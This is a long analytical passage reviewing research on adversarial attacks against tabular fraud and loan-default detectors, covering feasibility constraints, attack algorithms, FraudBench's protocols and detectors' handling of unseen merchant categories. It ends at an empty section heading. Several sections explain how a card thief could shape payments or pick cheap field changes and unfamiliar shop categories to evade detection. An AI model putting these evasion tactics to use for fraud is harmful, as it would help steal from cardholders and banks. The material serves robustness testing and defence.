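The aggregated features are the hardest to handle. Suppose a card has made four payments of $50 in the past day, and a search shows that the detector would pass the thief's next purchase if the average were $100. The thief can't set the average directly. Another payment of $300 would raise it to $100, but would also raise the count from four to five. To keep the count at four, he could wait until one of the old payments is more than a day old and then spend $250, but that would move the purchase to a later hour. In both cases, the extra payment also has to get past the detector.

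Lunghi and colleagues add that the thief usually doesn't know the card's history. Researchers who designed earlier attacks assumed that the thief could read it through malware on the cardholder's device. That is possible, but it takes much more work than stealing or cloning a card, so it is a poor default assumption.

### Feature space and problem space

The gap between an edited average and the payments needed to produce it illustrates a general difficulty. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "problem space" for the set of real objects, such as payments, programs or documents. The "feature space" is the set of numerical lists that a model can receive. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its list x, written φ(z) = x.

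The mapping from transaction histories to model features often can't be inverted. A bank can compute a card's average payment from its history, but it can't recover the history from the average, because payments of $20 and $80 have the same average as two payments of $50. Some lists of features couldn't come from any history, such as one with no payments in the past day and an average payment of $50 for that day. Images largely avoid the problem because an attacker can set each pixel separately.

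Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the altered object as

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

Here T is the real action or series of actions, δ* is the change the search was meant to achieve, and η, called the side-effect features, is whatever else changed because the object had to remain possible. In the stolen-card example, the two features are the payment count and the average payment. They start at (4, 50), and the intended change is (0, 50). The extra $300 payment produces (5, 100), so η is (1, 0). A higher count might make the next purchase look more or less suspicious, and the thief can't tell which without trying.

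Their own attack targeted an Android malware detector. They copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, along with the other code each piece needed to run. They built the attack on a general framework with four conditions that anyone designing a realistic attack should specify.

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make. Pierazzi and colleagues only added code and removed none. A thief can make another payment but can't delete an old one.
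- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does what the attacker needs. Checking this for programs in general is impossible, so the researchers define it by a set of tests that both versions must pass. For a thief, the test is whether the money or goods arrive.
- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives automatic steps outside the model. Software that removes unused code can undo an attack on a malware detector. Similarly, a payment system that rounds to whole cents would undo an attack that depends on a tenth of a cent.

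Plausibility matters less for card payments than for the software Pierazzi and colleagues studied. Lunghi and colleagues point out that investigators see only the few payments the system marks as most suspicious, so a thief who gets past the automatic checks has usually succeeded. A tester who required every altered payment to look innocent to an analyst would therefore leave out attacks that work.

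Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real attack exists only if a search in feature space, under the right constraints, has a solution. Showing that no permitted list of feature values fools the detector would therefore rule out real attacks, unless the constraints wrongly exclude some real payments. Finding a list that fools the detector guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce every permitted change by some real action. This condition roughly holds for changes to pixels, but not for changes to a card's history.

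### Rules written by experts and rules learned from data

Someone still has to write the constraints. Simonetto and colleagues provide a small language for this that supports comparisons, arithmetic, "and", "or", and references to a field's original value. Their software turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and increases with the size of the violation. The $9,000 loan with the old instalment would have a penalty of 33.21, the difference in dollars between the two instalments. A search for model failures can then reduce the penalty as it runs.

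The main risk of relying on an expert is that they leave out a rule, which lets impossible records through. The loan data have 47 fields, which form 1,081 pairs, but the researchers identified only ten relations. Most pairs probably have no fixed relation, though nobody can be sure the list is complete.

Even a list written by experts may contain limits taken from data. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) bounds each loan field by the smallest and largest values in the training set. These bounds sensibly keep a search away from absurd values, but they would also reject a loan one dollar larger than any in the training set, even if the lender would have made it.

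In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learn all the rules from data. Their method starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that some recorded example breaks. Suppose a bank has records of in-person payments for fuel and groceries, and of online payments for groceries and streaming. From these, the method can learn that fuel payments are always in person and streaming payments are always online. If a fuel company then launches an app that takes payments online, the fuel rule rejects every payment made through the app.

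Sheatsley and colleagues call a set of rules sound if it accepts no impossible record, and complete if it rejects no possible one. A setting, k, limits how many values a rule may list for each field. Raising k makes the rules sounder but less complete. At the highest k, the rules accept only the combinations already recorded, of which the fuel example has four. At k = 1, no rules remain in that example, so the checker would accept a streaming purchase made in person. They used k = 1 in their experiments to study the attacker with the most freedom. Many rules remain at that setting when records have more fields, and their network-traffic data, with 11 fields, yielded 5,330.

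Some of these rules match what experts know, such as the rule that a connection refused at the start carries no data. The method also learned that connections with certain errors were spread across many destinations. That pattern came almost entirely from attackers probing the network, so it describes their habits in one data set, and an attacker could break it at will.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested how often learned rules reject real records by learning the rules from training records alone and applying them to held-out test records. The rules rejected 1.7% of the network records and 0.45% of the records in a second data set, on phishing websites. Rules learned from the full data rejected up to 82% of the records that projected gradient descent had altered. The researchers conclude that the rules generalise well, which seems fair for ordinary records. But a single wrong rule can reject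 every record of a new kind, so the average rejection rate for ordinary records does not predict the rate for new kinds.

A rule such as "this merchant category never occurs" is the clearest example of a rule that transaction data alone can't establish. If none of 100,000 payments fall in a category, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 for its frequency. A bank that handles ten million payments a month could therefore still receive as many as 300 in that category, even if nothing about its customers changed. The card networks' list shows whether the category exists, so a tester should check the list rather than rely on the category's absence from the data.

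False rejections also make the model look more robust than it is. When Sheatsley and colleagues measured accuracy under attack, they counted every record that still broke a rule after repair as correctly classified. Enforcing the constraints raised accuracy by up to 34% on the phishing data. Part of that gain is real, because impossible records can't hurt anyone. But wherever a learned rule is wrong, this method counts an attack that would have worked as one the model stopped. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also proposes learning constraints where nobody has specified them, and any such method needs to be tested on real cases outside the data it learned from.

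Some combinations break no rule but still look wrong, such as a very large loan to someone with a very small income. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods for such cases. When an attack changes one field, the first method uses regression models to predict what the dependent fields should become. The second, class-specific anomaly detection, compares an altered record only with genuine records of the class that the model assigned to it, because a record can be normal for the data as a whole but unusual for that class.

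This check on coherence is useful but would probably add little for missed fraud. When a detector passes a fraud as legitimate, the check compares it with legitimate payments, which is almost the same as comparing it with all payments if 99.8% of payments are legitimate. Itzhakev and colleagues tested the method on hateful Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video transmission quality, so they have no direct evidence about fraud. The check also measures how unusual a record is, and a genuine payment in a new merchant category is unusual too.

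### Whether the right answer changes

A feasible flip is a changed record that satisfies every stated constraint and alters the model's decision. It exposes an error only if the new decision is wrong. Suppose a model rejects the $10,000 loan and accepts the repaired one for $9,000. The smaller loan is easier to repay, so both decisions may be right.

A stolen-card payment is still fraud if the amount changes or the thief goes to a pharmacy instead of an electronics shop. It is also still fraud if the time changes, unless the search moves the payment to before the theft, when the thief couldn't have made it. With other kinds of fraud, changes like these can more easily make the payment legitimate. If a swindler persuades a cardholder to pay a fake shop, the payment is fraud because of who receives the money, and the same payment to an honest grocer would be legitimate.

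A change can also leave a payment fraudulent but pointless for the fraudster. *Detecting organized eCommerce fraud using scalable categorical clustering* (2019) describes this for online orders. A typing error in the street address makes an order look less like the fraudster's other orders, and the parcel may still arrive, but changing the card number defeats the purpose of the fraud. A tester who counts every missed payment equally gives a thief who cuts his purchases to one cent the same weight as one who takes $400.

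When testers can't determine the correct label from who acted, they need another assumption. Sheatsley and colleagues keep each altered record within the range of values already seen for its class. In their network data, attacks that flood a server have packet rates between about 0.75 and 1 on a normalised scale, so an altered flood has to stay in that range. The assumption is reasonable for floods, which need a lot of traffic, but it would be wrong for stolen cards, because a thief's $4 purchase is fraud even if every earlier fraud was above $20.

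### How well automated checks agree with people

The best evidence on automated validity checks comes from images, where people can judge the results. Riccio and Tonella found that two automated validators agreed with human assessors 78% of the time on average. But most of the images were valid, so by their figures, a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with the assessors about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. Such a validator would be useless because, like a fraud detector that never flags anything, it would miss every case it was meant to catch.

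The number of invalid images caught is more informative. Of the 95 images that the assessors agreed were invalid, one validator rejected 40 and the other rejected 29. Most of these rejected images came from a batch of 76 black-and-white house numbers, which looked unlike the colour photographs in the training data. One validator rejected the whole batch and the other rejected all but one, although the assessors could read 46 of the numbers.

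In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched for images that fooled a classifier by altering the compressed codes from which a generative model builds pictures. They did not use automated validators because, they argued, these check only whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it still belongs to its original class. They used 364 human assessors, two for each image, and reported validity and label preservation separately.

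| Generator and task, larger changes | Images that fooled the classifier | Judged valid | Valid and still in the original class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Variational autoencoder, handwritten digits | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| Diffusion model, house numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Diffusion model, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Diffusion model, pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The assessors confirmed only four of the 95 house numbers as classifier errors, but all 95 would have counted as errors without the human check. The size of the change was also a poor guide to validity. For teddy bear pictures, all three types of generative model produced a higher share of valid images when the search started with larger steps.

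These percentages don't carry over to payments. A person can read a digit at a glance but can't tell from a payment record whether the record is possible or who made the payment. But payments and loans have exact rules that images lack, so a program can check a one-hot row or an instalment automatically. The difference between a familiar record and a possible one does carry over, as does the need to check the right answer separately. A bank that filtered its test records with an anomaly detector trained on past payments would probably discard real frauds in new merchant categories before testing whether its fraud detector could catch them.

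## Valid attacks on fraud detectors and what they show

None of the altered loan applications fooled the network when they were repaired to follow the rules for valid applications after the search had finished. When Simonetto and colleagues built those rules into the search, the same network failed on 97.48% of the applications.

### Searching within the rules

Projected gradient descent follows the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The constrained version, C-PGD, climbs a different quantity:

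$$L'(x) = L(x,y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x)$$

Here L is the model's error on record x with right answer y, and there is one penalty for each rule that x breaks. After each step, the attack also repairs rules that gradients handle badly. C-PGD succeeded on 9.85% of the loan applications but never on a set of network-traffic records with 360 rules linking their fields. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the penalties, whose gradients often point in conflicting directions.

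The other method, MoEvA2, imitates evolution. It starts with many copies of one real record, which obeys the rules because it is real. In each round it mixes pairs of records, randomly changes the fields an attacker controls, and keeps the records that do best on three measures: how strongly the model classifies them as innocent, how close they are to the original, and how small their total penalty is. This method produced the 97.48% success rate on the loans and reached 100% on the network traffic. It needs only the model's scores, so it also works on models built from decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Against random forests, which average many such trees, it succeeded on 41.51% of the loans and 5.41% of the traffic records.

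All these searches started from the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as loans that borrowers failed to repay. Every success therefore changes the model's prediction in the direction the attacker wants, although a smaller loan may really deserve approval.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improves the gradient method and then combines it with evolutionary search. Its gradient attack, CAPGD, keeps its step size while the error is rising and halves it when progress stalls. It carries some momentum from one step to the next, repairs the record at every step, and runs from two starting points, the original record and a random one nearby. The combined attack, CAA, tries CAPGD first and uses the slower evolutionary search only on the records where CAPGD fails.

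TabTransformer, one of the networks for the loan data, correctly rejected 69.5% of the bad loans before any attack. CAPGD cut this to 27.1% in 5 seconds, and evolutionary search cut it to 10.7% in 124 seconds. Combining the two cut it to 7.9% in 83 seconds. Across 20 pairings of model and data set, another method beat the combination only once, by 0.6 percentage points.

A model can also look robust because the search for attacks stopped too early. On the network-traffic data, a network called RLN caught 94.0% of malicious records after the standard 100 rounds of evolutionary search. That fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. Two other networks remained robust at every search length the researchers tried. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on a model's robustness, since a longer or better search can only lower it.

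The same caution applies to a defence that Simonetto and colleagues proposed in their earlier paper. They took pairs of important fields that the attacker controls and gave the model an extra field for each pair, equal to 1 if exactly one of the two values was above average. An altered record then had to keep the extra fields consistent. MoEvA2's success rate on the loan network fell from 97.48% to 80.43%. But a lender would compute the extra fields itself from whatever the borrower submits, so they would always be correct in a real application. At least part of the drop may come from the search having to keep these fields consistent, which a borrower would not have to do. A search that recomputed them after each change might succeed more often.

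### One benchmark, and a measure that looks at one class

*TabularBench*, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, used the combined attack to compare more than 200 neural networks on five data sets: botnet traffic, loans, malware, phishing sites and the survival of intensive-care patients. None contains payment fraud, so the loans are the nearest case. The table gives the percentage of bad loans that each network rejected. For adversarial training, the researchers added altered records with their correct labels to the training data.

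| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Before any attack, the accuracies of the five networks with ordinary training are within about three points of each other. Under attack, they range from 0% to 53.6%, so a bank could not use ordinary accuracy to identify the networks that best withstand attack. Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more robust, helped VIME a little, and made STG and TabNet much worse.

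These figures cover only one class. TabNet's score of zero means it approved every bad loan in the test after adversarial training. A network with the opposite fault, rejecting every applicant, would score 100% with or without an attack. On the phishing data, adversarial training raised TabNet's score under attack from 11.0% to 91.8%, and its score without an attack from 93.4% to 99.5%. That may be a real improvement, or the network may have started flagging legitimate sites too, and only the false-alarm rate could show which.

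### A budget in money

All these attacks limit the distance between the altered record and the original, treating each as a list of numbers. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue that distance is the wrong limit for fraud. They imagine a thief making a $200 payment from an Android phone. Nobody can say whether changing the amount to $201, or the phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and the thief has no reason to care about anything but how much the change would cost him.

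They therefore replace distance with a cost c(x, x′), the money needed to turn record x into x′. It can differ between fields, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. One kind of attacker in their framework has a fixed budget. Another looks for a profit, or utility, of at least τ:

$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x,x') \geq \tau$$

Here g is what the attacker gains if the payment goes through. If the changes don't affect the gain, the condition becomes $c(x,x') \leq g(x)-\tau$, so each payment has its own budget. An attacker who wants at least $50 in profit can spend up to $450 disguising a $500 purchase but only $10 disguising a $60 one.

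Kireev and colleagues tested this on IEEE-CIS, a set of about 590,000 online payments that the company Vesta and an engineering society released for a 2019 competition. They priced a change of device type at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20. In one-hot form, all three changes are the same size, so a limit on distance doesn't distinguish the $0.10 change from the $20 one.

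The search changes one field at a time, choosing the change that improves the model's score most per dollar. Averaged over three kinds of model, it succeeded 45.3% of the time with a budget of $10 and 56.6% with $30. A $10 budget is too small to buy a card, so every success at that level cost 30 cents or less. Nearly all the test payments could evade detection by TabNet, one of the models, at an average profit of $125.

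That profit is probably too high. Kireev and colleagues count the full payment as gain, without deducting the cost of acquiring the stolen card or the loss from selling the goods at a discount. They also let the attacker query the detector freely, and their searches can take thousands of queries. A thief who had to send a real payment for each query would soon attract attention.

Under the framework, a defence is also worth having only if it is more accurate than deleting every field that the attacker can change. Deletion makes the attack impossible but lowers accuracy somewhat. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, deleting the three fields lowered accuracy on IEEE-CIS from 75.5% to 68.5%. For a detector of automated Twitter accounts, the same step lowered it only from 77.5% to 77.3%. Some more elaborate defences fail this test, including adversarial training against a $30 budget on IEEE-CIS,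 which lowered accuracy so much that deletion was the better choice.

On a third data set, of home loan applications, training against a fixed budget gave little protection from attackers who seek a profit, and in some settings it raised their profit. A fixed budget protects small and large loans equally, although a criminal can profitably spend far more to get a large one. Training with a budget tied to each loan's value worked better. Even the loosest version, which guarded only against attackers who wanted a profit of a million dollars, cut the attacks' success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Both methods require the bank to estimate what each change to an application costs a criminal. Kireev and colleagues say that an estimate no higher than the true cost is enough for safety, but one far below it would presumably reduce accuracy by guarding against attacks that nobody could afford.

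### Whether a human reviewer matters

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella and colleagues (2021) instead seek changes that a person reviewing a suspicious payment would not notice. As Kireev and colleagues describe the method, it permits larger changes to fields that matter less, judged by their correlation with the right answer. It does not guarantee that the resulting record is possible.

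In their 2024 paper, Simonetto and colleagues partly agree with Cartella. They cite research with a major bank in which manual checks by staff could block attacks on an automated system. But they point out that nobody had tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility on people or compared them with each other. An analyst may look first at a misspelt name, even if the name field correlates weakly with fraud.

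The risk of discovery can be counted as a cost, so the dispute is smaller than it looks. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from the gain. Suppose a reviewer would catch a payment 10% of the time, and the thief could lower that risk to 2% by spending $20 to make the payment look more ordinary. On a $500 purchase, the expected loss would fall from $50 to $10, so spending the $20 would be worthwhile. On a $100 purchase, it would fall only from $10 to $2, which wouldn't justify the expense.

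How much a test should weigh human review depends on how often that review happens. An officer may well read a large loan application before approving it, so it is reasonable to require that attacks on loan models be imperceptible. Investigators see few card payments, so imperceptibility is a poor requirement for tests of card-fraud detectors.

### Attackers who know less

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can see the model's gradients or at least its scores, and can set the fields of a record directly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker doesn't know the bank's model. They attack models that read a customer's sequence of payments, each with a merchant category code and an amount, and they concentrate on attacks that add payments to the end of the sequence. They report that a couple of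 added payments are enough to fool a deep-learning model. The attack stays within what a card user can do because it adds payments instead of editing features computed from them.

Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA, an attack for card fraud. It learns by trial and error, using reinforcement learning to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating kinds that have already passed. They tested it on three data sets against two detectors and found it effective even though the attacker doesn't know the cardholder's history. The thief can lose a card with each refused payment, so a bank judging the threat needs to know how many refusals come before the attack becomes profitable, as well as its success rate.

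### FraudBench and its four protocols

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much a model's assessment depends on how rules are treated. On four public data sets, they varied only the rules and kept the data, model, attack and size of change the same. To limit computation, they drew 10% of each data set and used a fifth of that sample for testing. The last column of the table is calculated from those shares.

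| Data set | Records | Share of fraud or default | Frauds or defaults in the test set, about |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 10 |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | 410 |
| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 5,400 |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 160 |

CCFD is useful only as a control. Its publishers replaced most of the fields with mathematical mixtures of the originals to protect customers, so nobody can write rules for them. Ten frauds are also too few for a stable score. The main model was a small neural network, and the main attack was CAPGD with ten steps. Zeng and colleagues ran it under these protocols:

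- **Protocol A** ignores the rules. It accepts fractional card types and inconsistent instalments.
- **Protocol B** runs the same attack and then discards the impossible records.
- **Protocol C1** repairs the record after every step. For loans, it recomputes the instalment from the amount, rate and term. For payments, it turns each one-hot row back into a single category by setting the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0.
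- **Protocol C2** makes the same repairs and also freezes the fields that the attacker can't change in practice.

The table shows the number of feasible flips and the PR-AUC under each protocol. The counts include fractions because they are averages over three runs.

| Data set and measure | No attack | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lending Club, feasible flips | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
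| Lending Club, PR-AUC | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS, feasible flips | – | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov, feasible flips | – | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Sparkov, PR-AUC | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

On CCFD, the score fell from 0.683 to 0.598 under both A and B, and the attack changed no decisions.

The Lending Club result is the clearest. Under Protocol B, the network seems almost immune, with fewer than four feasible flips, but Protocol C2 finds 2,832 with the same limit on the size of each change. The count under B is low because the attack generated impossible records. Simonetto and colleagues found the same pattern on loans from the same lender, using searches that started only from bad loans, so this conclusion doesn't depend on one benchmark.

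Zeng and colleagues describe the attack in Protocols A and B as unmodified CAPGD, but the published version already penalises broken rules and repairs the record at each step, so they presumably ran it without giving it any rules. Protocol C1 is closer to the attack as its designers intended it, so the contrast is not a criticism of CAPGD.

Freezing fields restricts the attacker, yet it raised the number of feasible attacks on Lending Club from 2,071 under C1 to 2,832 under C2. The total number of changed decisions barely moved. Under C1, 73.2% of them came from feasible records, which implies a total of about 2,829. Under C2 there were 2,832, all from feasible records. Freezing fields probably raised the feasible count by keeping the search away from fields with rules that the C1 repair doesn't cover, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

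Freezing fields made a difference on IEEE-CIS. The same calculation gives about 198 changed decisions under C1, of which 93.7 were feasible, and only 4.3 changed decisions under C2. The results on these two data sets support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that obeying the rules and changing only what the attacker can control are separate requirements.

### What a budget of 0.1 leaves out

Zeng and colleagues allow each column of the data to change by at most 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for a numeric field. For a category, the limit has a consequence their paper does not mention.

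Suppose a payment's merchant category is stored as a 1 in column k and a 0 in every other column. After a step within the budget, column k is at least 0.9 and no other column is above 0.1. The repair then sets the largest entry to 1, which is always column k. The budget is measured from the original record at every step, so further steps don't help:

$$x'_k \geq 0.9 > 0.1 \geq x'_j \quad \text{for every } j \neq k$$

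If the code follows the published equations and leaves one-hot columns as zeros and ones, the repaired attack cannot change a merchant category, a card type or any other category encoded this way at any budget below 0.5. In that case, the feasible flips on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov must come entirely from numeric fields, such as the amount, so they provide no evidence about a thief who switches to a different kind of shop.

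This changes how to interpret the low count on IEEE-CIS. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the detector is hard to fool there because it relies on fields outside the attacker's control. Yet Kireev and colleagues attacked models trained on the same data by changing only device type, email domain and card type, and succeeded about half the time. These fields are categorical, so the repaired attack in FraudBench would have restored their original values. The two studies used different models and samples, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the count of 4.3 feasible flips is probably low partly because the budget forbids changing the device, even though that costs only ten cents. Zeng and colleagues call the budget a standardised stress test and say that future work should use money or profit instead.

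The Lending Club figure may have the opposite problem. The repair for that data covers the instalment formula but not one-hot rows, and the only one-hot rule the paper names there is for the loan's term. The loan's stated purpose is also a category, and borrowers may change it. Unless an unlisted rule prevents it, some of the 2,832 feasible records could have a mixed purpose, such as nine-tenths one category and one-tenth another.

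A flip is any changed decision, including a legitimate payment that the model now calls fraud. That change would annoy a customer but wouldn't help a fraudster. The published counts don't separate these false alarms from fraud that the model now misses. About 11,400 of the roughly 11,800 test payments from IEEE-CIS are legitimate, so false alarms could make up a large part of the 93.7 flips. Lending Club has a different problem, because its label records whether the borrower repaid and so doesn't distinguish fraud from a default caused by losing a job.

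The largest effect in FraudBench concerns loans, and the evidence on payment fraud is much more limited. On Sparkov, Protocol C2 found 13 feasible flips among about 26,000 simulated payments. Three runs are too few to conclude much from the difference between 13 and 17.

On Lending Club, PR-AUC can't show which of the attacks under A, C1 and C2 is strongest, because they all reduce it to the lowest possible score. That score is about 0.11 and occurs when every repaid loan is ranked as riskier than every default. A random ranking would score about 0.2. The IEEE-CIS score under C1 is also misleading, because more than half of the altered records used to compute it still broke a rule.

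### Rankings and defences

Zeng and colleagues also compared the neural network with XGBoost, a widely used model that combines many decision trees, and with an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities of the network, XGBoost and a logistic regression. They ran this comparison with Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores. The table gives the PR-AUC of each model under Protocols A and B.

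| Data set | Network, A | Network, B | XGBoost, A | XGBoost, B | Ensemble, A | Ensemble, B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CCFD | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 | 0.432 | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121 | 0.305 | 0.179 | 0.360 | 0.139 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | 0.625 | 0.109 | 0.678 | 0.074 | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the order reverses, with the network best under A and worst under B. On Lending Club, XGBoost leads under A and the ensemble leads narrowly under B. On Sparkov, XGBoost ranks first under both A and B, but the other two models swap ranks.

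The protocol matters for choosing a model, but neither of these rankings is the one a bank needs. Protocol A rewards resistance to impossible records, and Protocol B ranks the models almost as if there were no attack. On IEEE-CIS, for example, the CAPGD attack produced no possible records, yet the network's score under B is 0.433, exactly its score on unaltered payments, apparently because the calculation replaced each impossible record with the original. Zeng and colleagues didn't run Square Attack under Protocol C, so the ranking under valid attacks remains unknown.

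The Square Attack flip counts also put a different model first on Lending Club. XGBoost has about 290 flips, against 2,797 for the network and 2,836 for the ensemble, which Protocol B ranks first. Scores also depend on the attack. XGBoost on CCFD scores 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final decisions. Both numbers are imprecise because the test set has about ten frauds, but the gap between them is large.

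The comparison of defences uses Protocol C2, except on CCFD, where it has to use Protocol A. Input validation here means clipping any number more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit before scoring the record. The figures are PR-AUC under attack.

| Data set | Network, no defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
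| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Input validation never helped. The attack moves a number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so very few altered values reach the clipping limit. Clipping also shrinks genuine extreme values, including large amounts that may be signs of fraud, which would explain why it made the network worse on both IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

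The ensemble did best on CCFD and very badly on the other three data sets. Its score of 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is slightly below that of a random ranking. Under Protocol B, the same type of ensemble came a close second on that data set, at 0.516, although with a different attack.

Adversarial training was the best defence for the network on all three data sets that have rules. The gain on Lending Club is large, but the gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are harder to interpret. On IEEE-CIS, the adversarially trained network scores 0.453 under attack, higher than the standard network's 0.433 with no attack, so part of the gain may come from a better model of ordinary payments. The adversarially trained network's score on unaltered payments would help separate this effect from resistance to attack, but the paper's tables don't include it.

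The defence was also tested against the same kind of attack that had supplied its training examples, and the earlier loan experiments show how little such a test can prove. After Simonetto and colleagues retrained their loan network on records from the evolutionary search, that search still succeeded on 85.20% of the loans. The success rate of C-PGD fell from 9.85% to 2.70%, which on its own would suggest that the network was nearly immune.

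## Fraud in merchant categories the model never saw

A thief can get a payment past a detector without disguising it, by using the stolen card at a kind of shop that is missing from the detector's training data. FraudBench provides little evidence of how well this works, because its limit on the size of changes appears to keep every payment in its original merchant category.

### Where the code comes from

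When a merchant signs up to take cards, its bank, called the acquirer, assigns it a merchant category code. The acquirer chooses the code that best fits the merchant's main business from a list that the card networks maintain, such as 5411 for supermarkets or 5912 for pharmacies. In the payment records that *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) describes, the code belongs to the terminal that takes the payment. A gift card bought at a supermarket is therefore coded as groceries, because the code depends on what the merchant mainly sells.

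Category codes can also be wrong, because some merchants report a false category to the payment company. Fraud in a line of business new to the model can then appear under a familiar code, and a test based on codes would miss it. *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions* (2020) proposes predicting each merchant's category and flagging the merchant if the reported one isn't among the most probable.

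A merchant category code can be missing from a detector's training data because the card networks added it later, because the bank entered a new country, or because the category is so rare that it happened to have no examples.

New merchants are a much more common problem than new categories. *INTENT* (2026) points out that a bank's model has to handle merchants that opened after its training ended. The category code helps here, because the model can use the records of other pharmacies to assess a new one, but it has no comparable records for a new category.

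### What a model does with an unseen code

The detector still returns a score for a payment with an unseen code, and the encoding largely determines what the code contributes to it.

With one-hot encoding, a payment in an unseen merchant category matches none of the known columns, so its row is all zeros. In a linear model, each known category adds a learned weight to the score, but a row of zeros adds nothing. Engineers often drop one category's column, because zeros in all the others already identify that category. If they dropped the column for groceries, the model treats every unseen category as groceries. A validity check that requires each row to add up to 1 would reject a genuine payment in an unseen category as impossible.

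Engineers may instead merge rare merchant codes into an "other" category before training and assign unseen codes to it too. A payment with an unseen code then gets the average risk of a mixed group of small categories, which might include both piano tuners and betting shops.

A third method replaces the code with the category's past fraud rate. Because small categories give unreliable rates, engineers usually pull each rate towards the overall average:

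$$\text{rate}_c = \frac{f_c + m\,r}{n_c + m}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of training payments in category c, $f_c$ is the number of frauds among them, r is the overall fraud rate, and m sets how much weight r gets. If r is 0.2% and m is 1,000, a category with 10 frauds in 500 payments gets a smoothed rate of 0.8% instead of its raw 2%. An unseen category has no payments and no frauds, so it gets exactly 0.2%. The detector in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) uses two smoothed rates, one for the merchant and one for its category. This gives an unfamiliar merchant a sensible starting value if its category is known.

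Neural networks often represent each merchant category with an embedding, a short list of numbers learned during training. If engineers reserve an embedding for a category that never occurs in the training data, that embedding keeps its random starting values. Two copies of the network trained from different random starts may then score the same payment in that category differently.

Hashing avoids the need for a fixed list of values. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment-risk model at Ant International that turns each payment, device or network attribute into a pattern of 128 bits, four of them set to 1. Two different values share a pattern about once in a million pairs, so the model can detect that a customer has switched to a new card, although the pattern contains no information about what the new value means. If a bank hashed 320 merchant codes this way,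 each bit would belong to about ten of them, and an unseen code would get a blend of effects learned from unrelated categories.

In a decision tree, a payment with an unseen merchant code takes the "no" branch at every question like "is this an electronics shop?" and is grouped with the known payments that did the same. If the tree treats codes as ordinary numbers, it sorts the payment by the code's numerical value, which is sometimes reasonable because card networks often give related businesses nearby codes. Some software treats an unseen code as a missing value and sends the payment down a default branch. If the training data had no missing codes, the choice of branch was not learned from the data.

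With any of these defaults, the detector still uses the amount, hour, country and recent payments, so it isn't useless. The bank has to measure how much these inputs help in an unfamiliar category.

### A category with no labelled fraud

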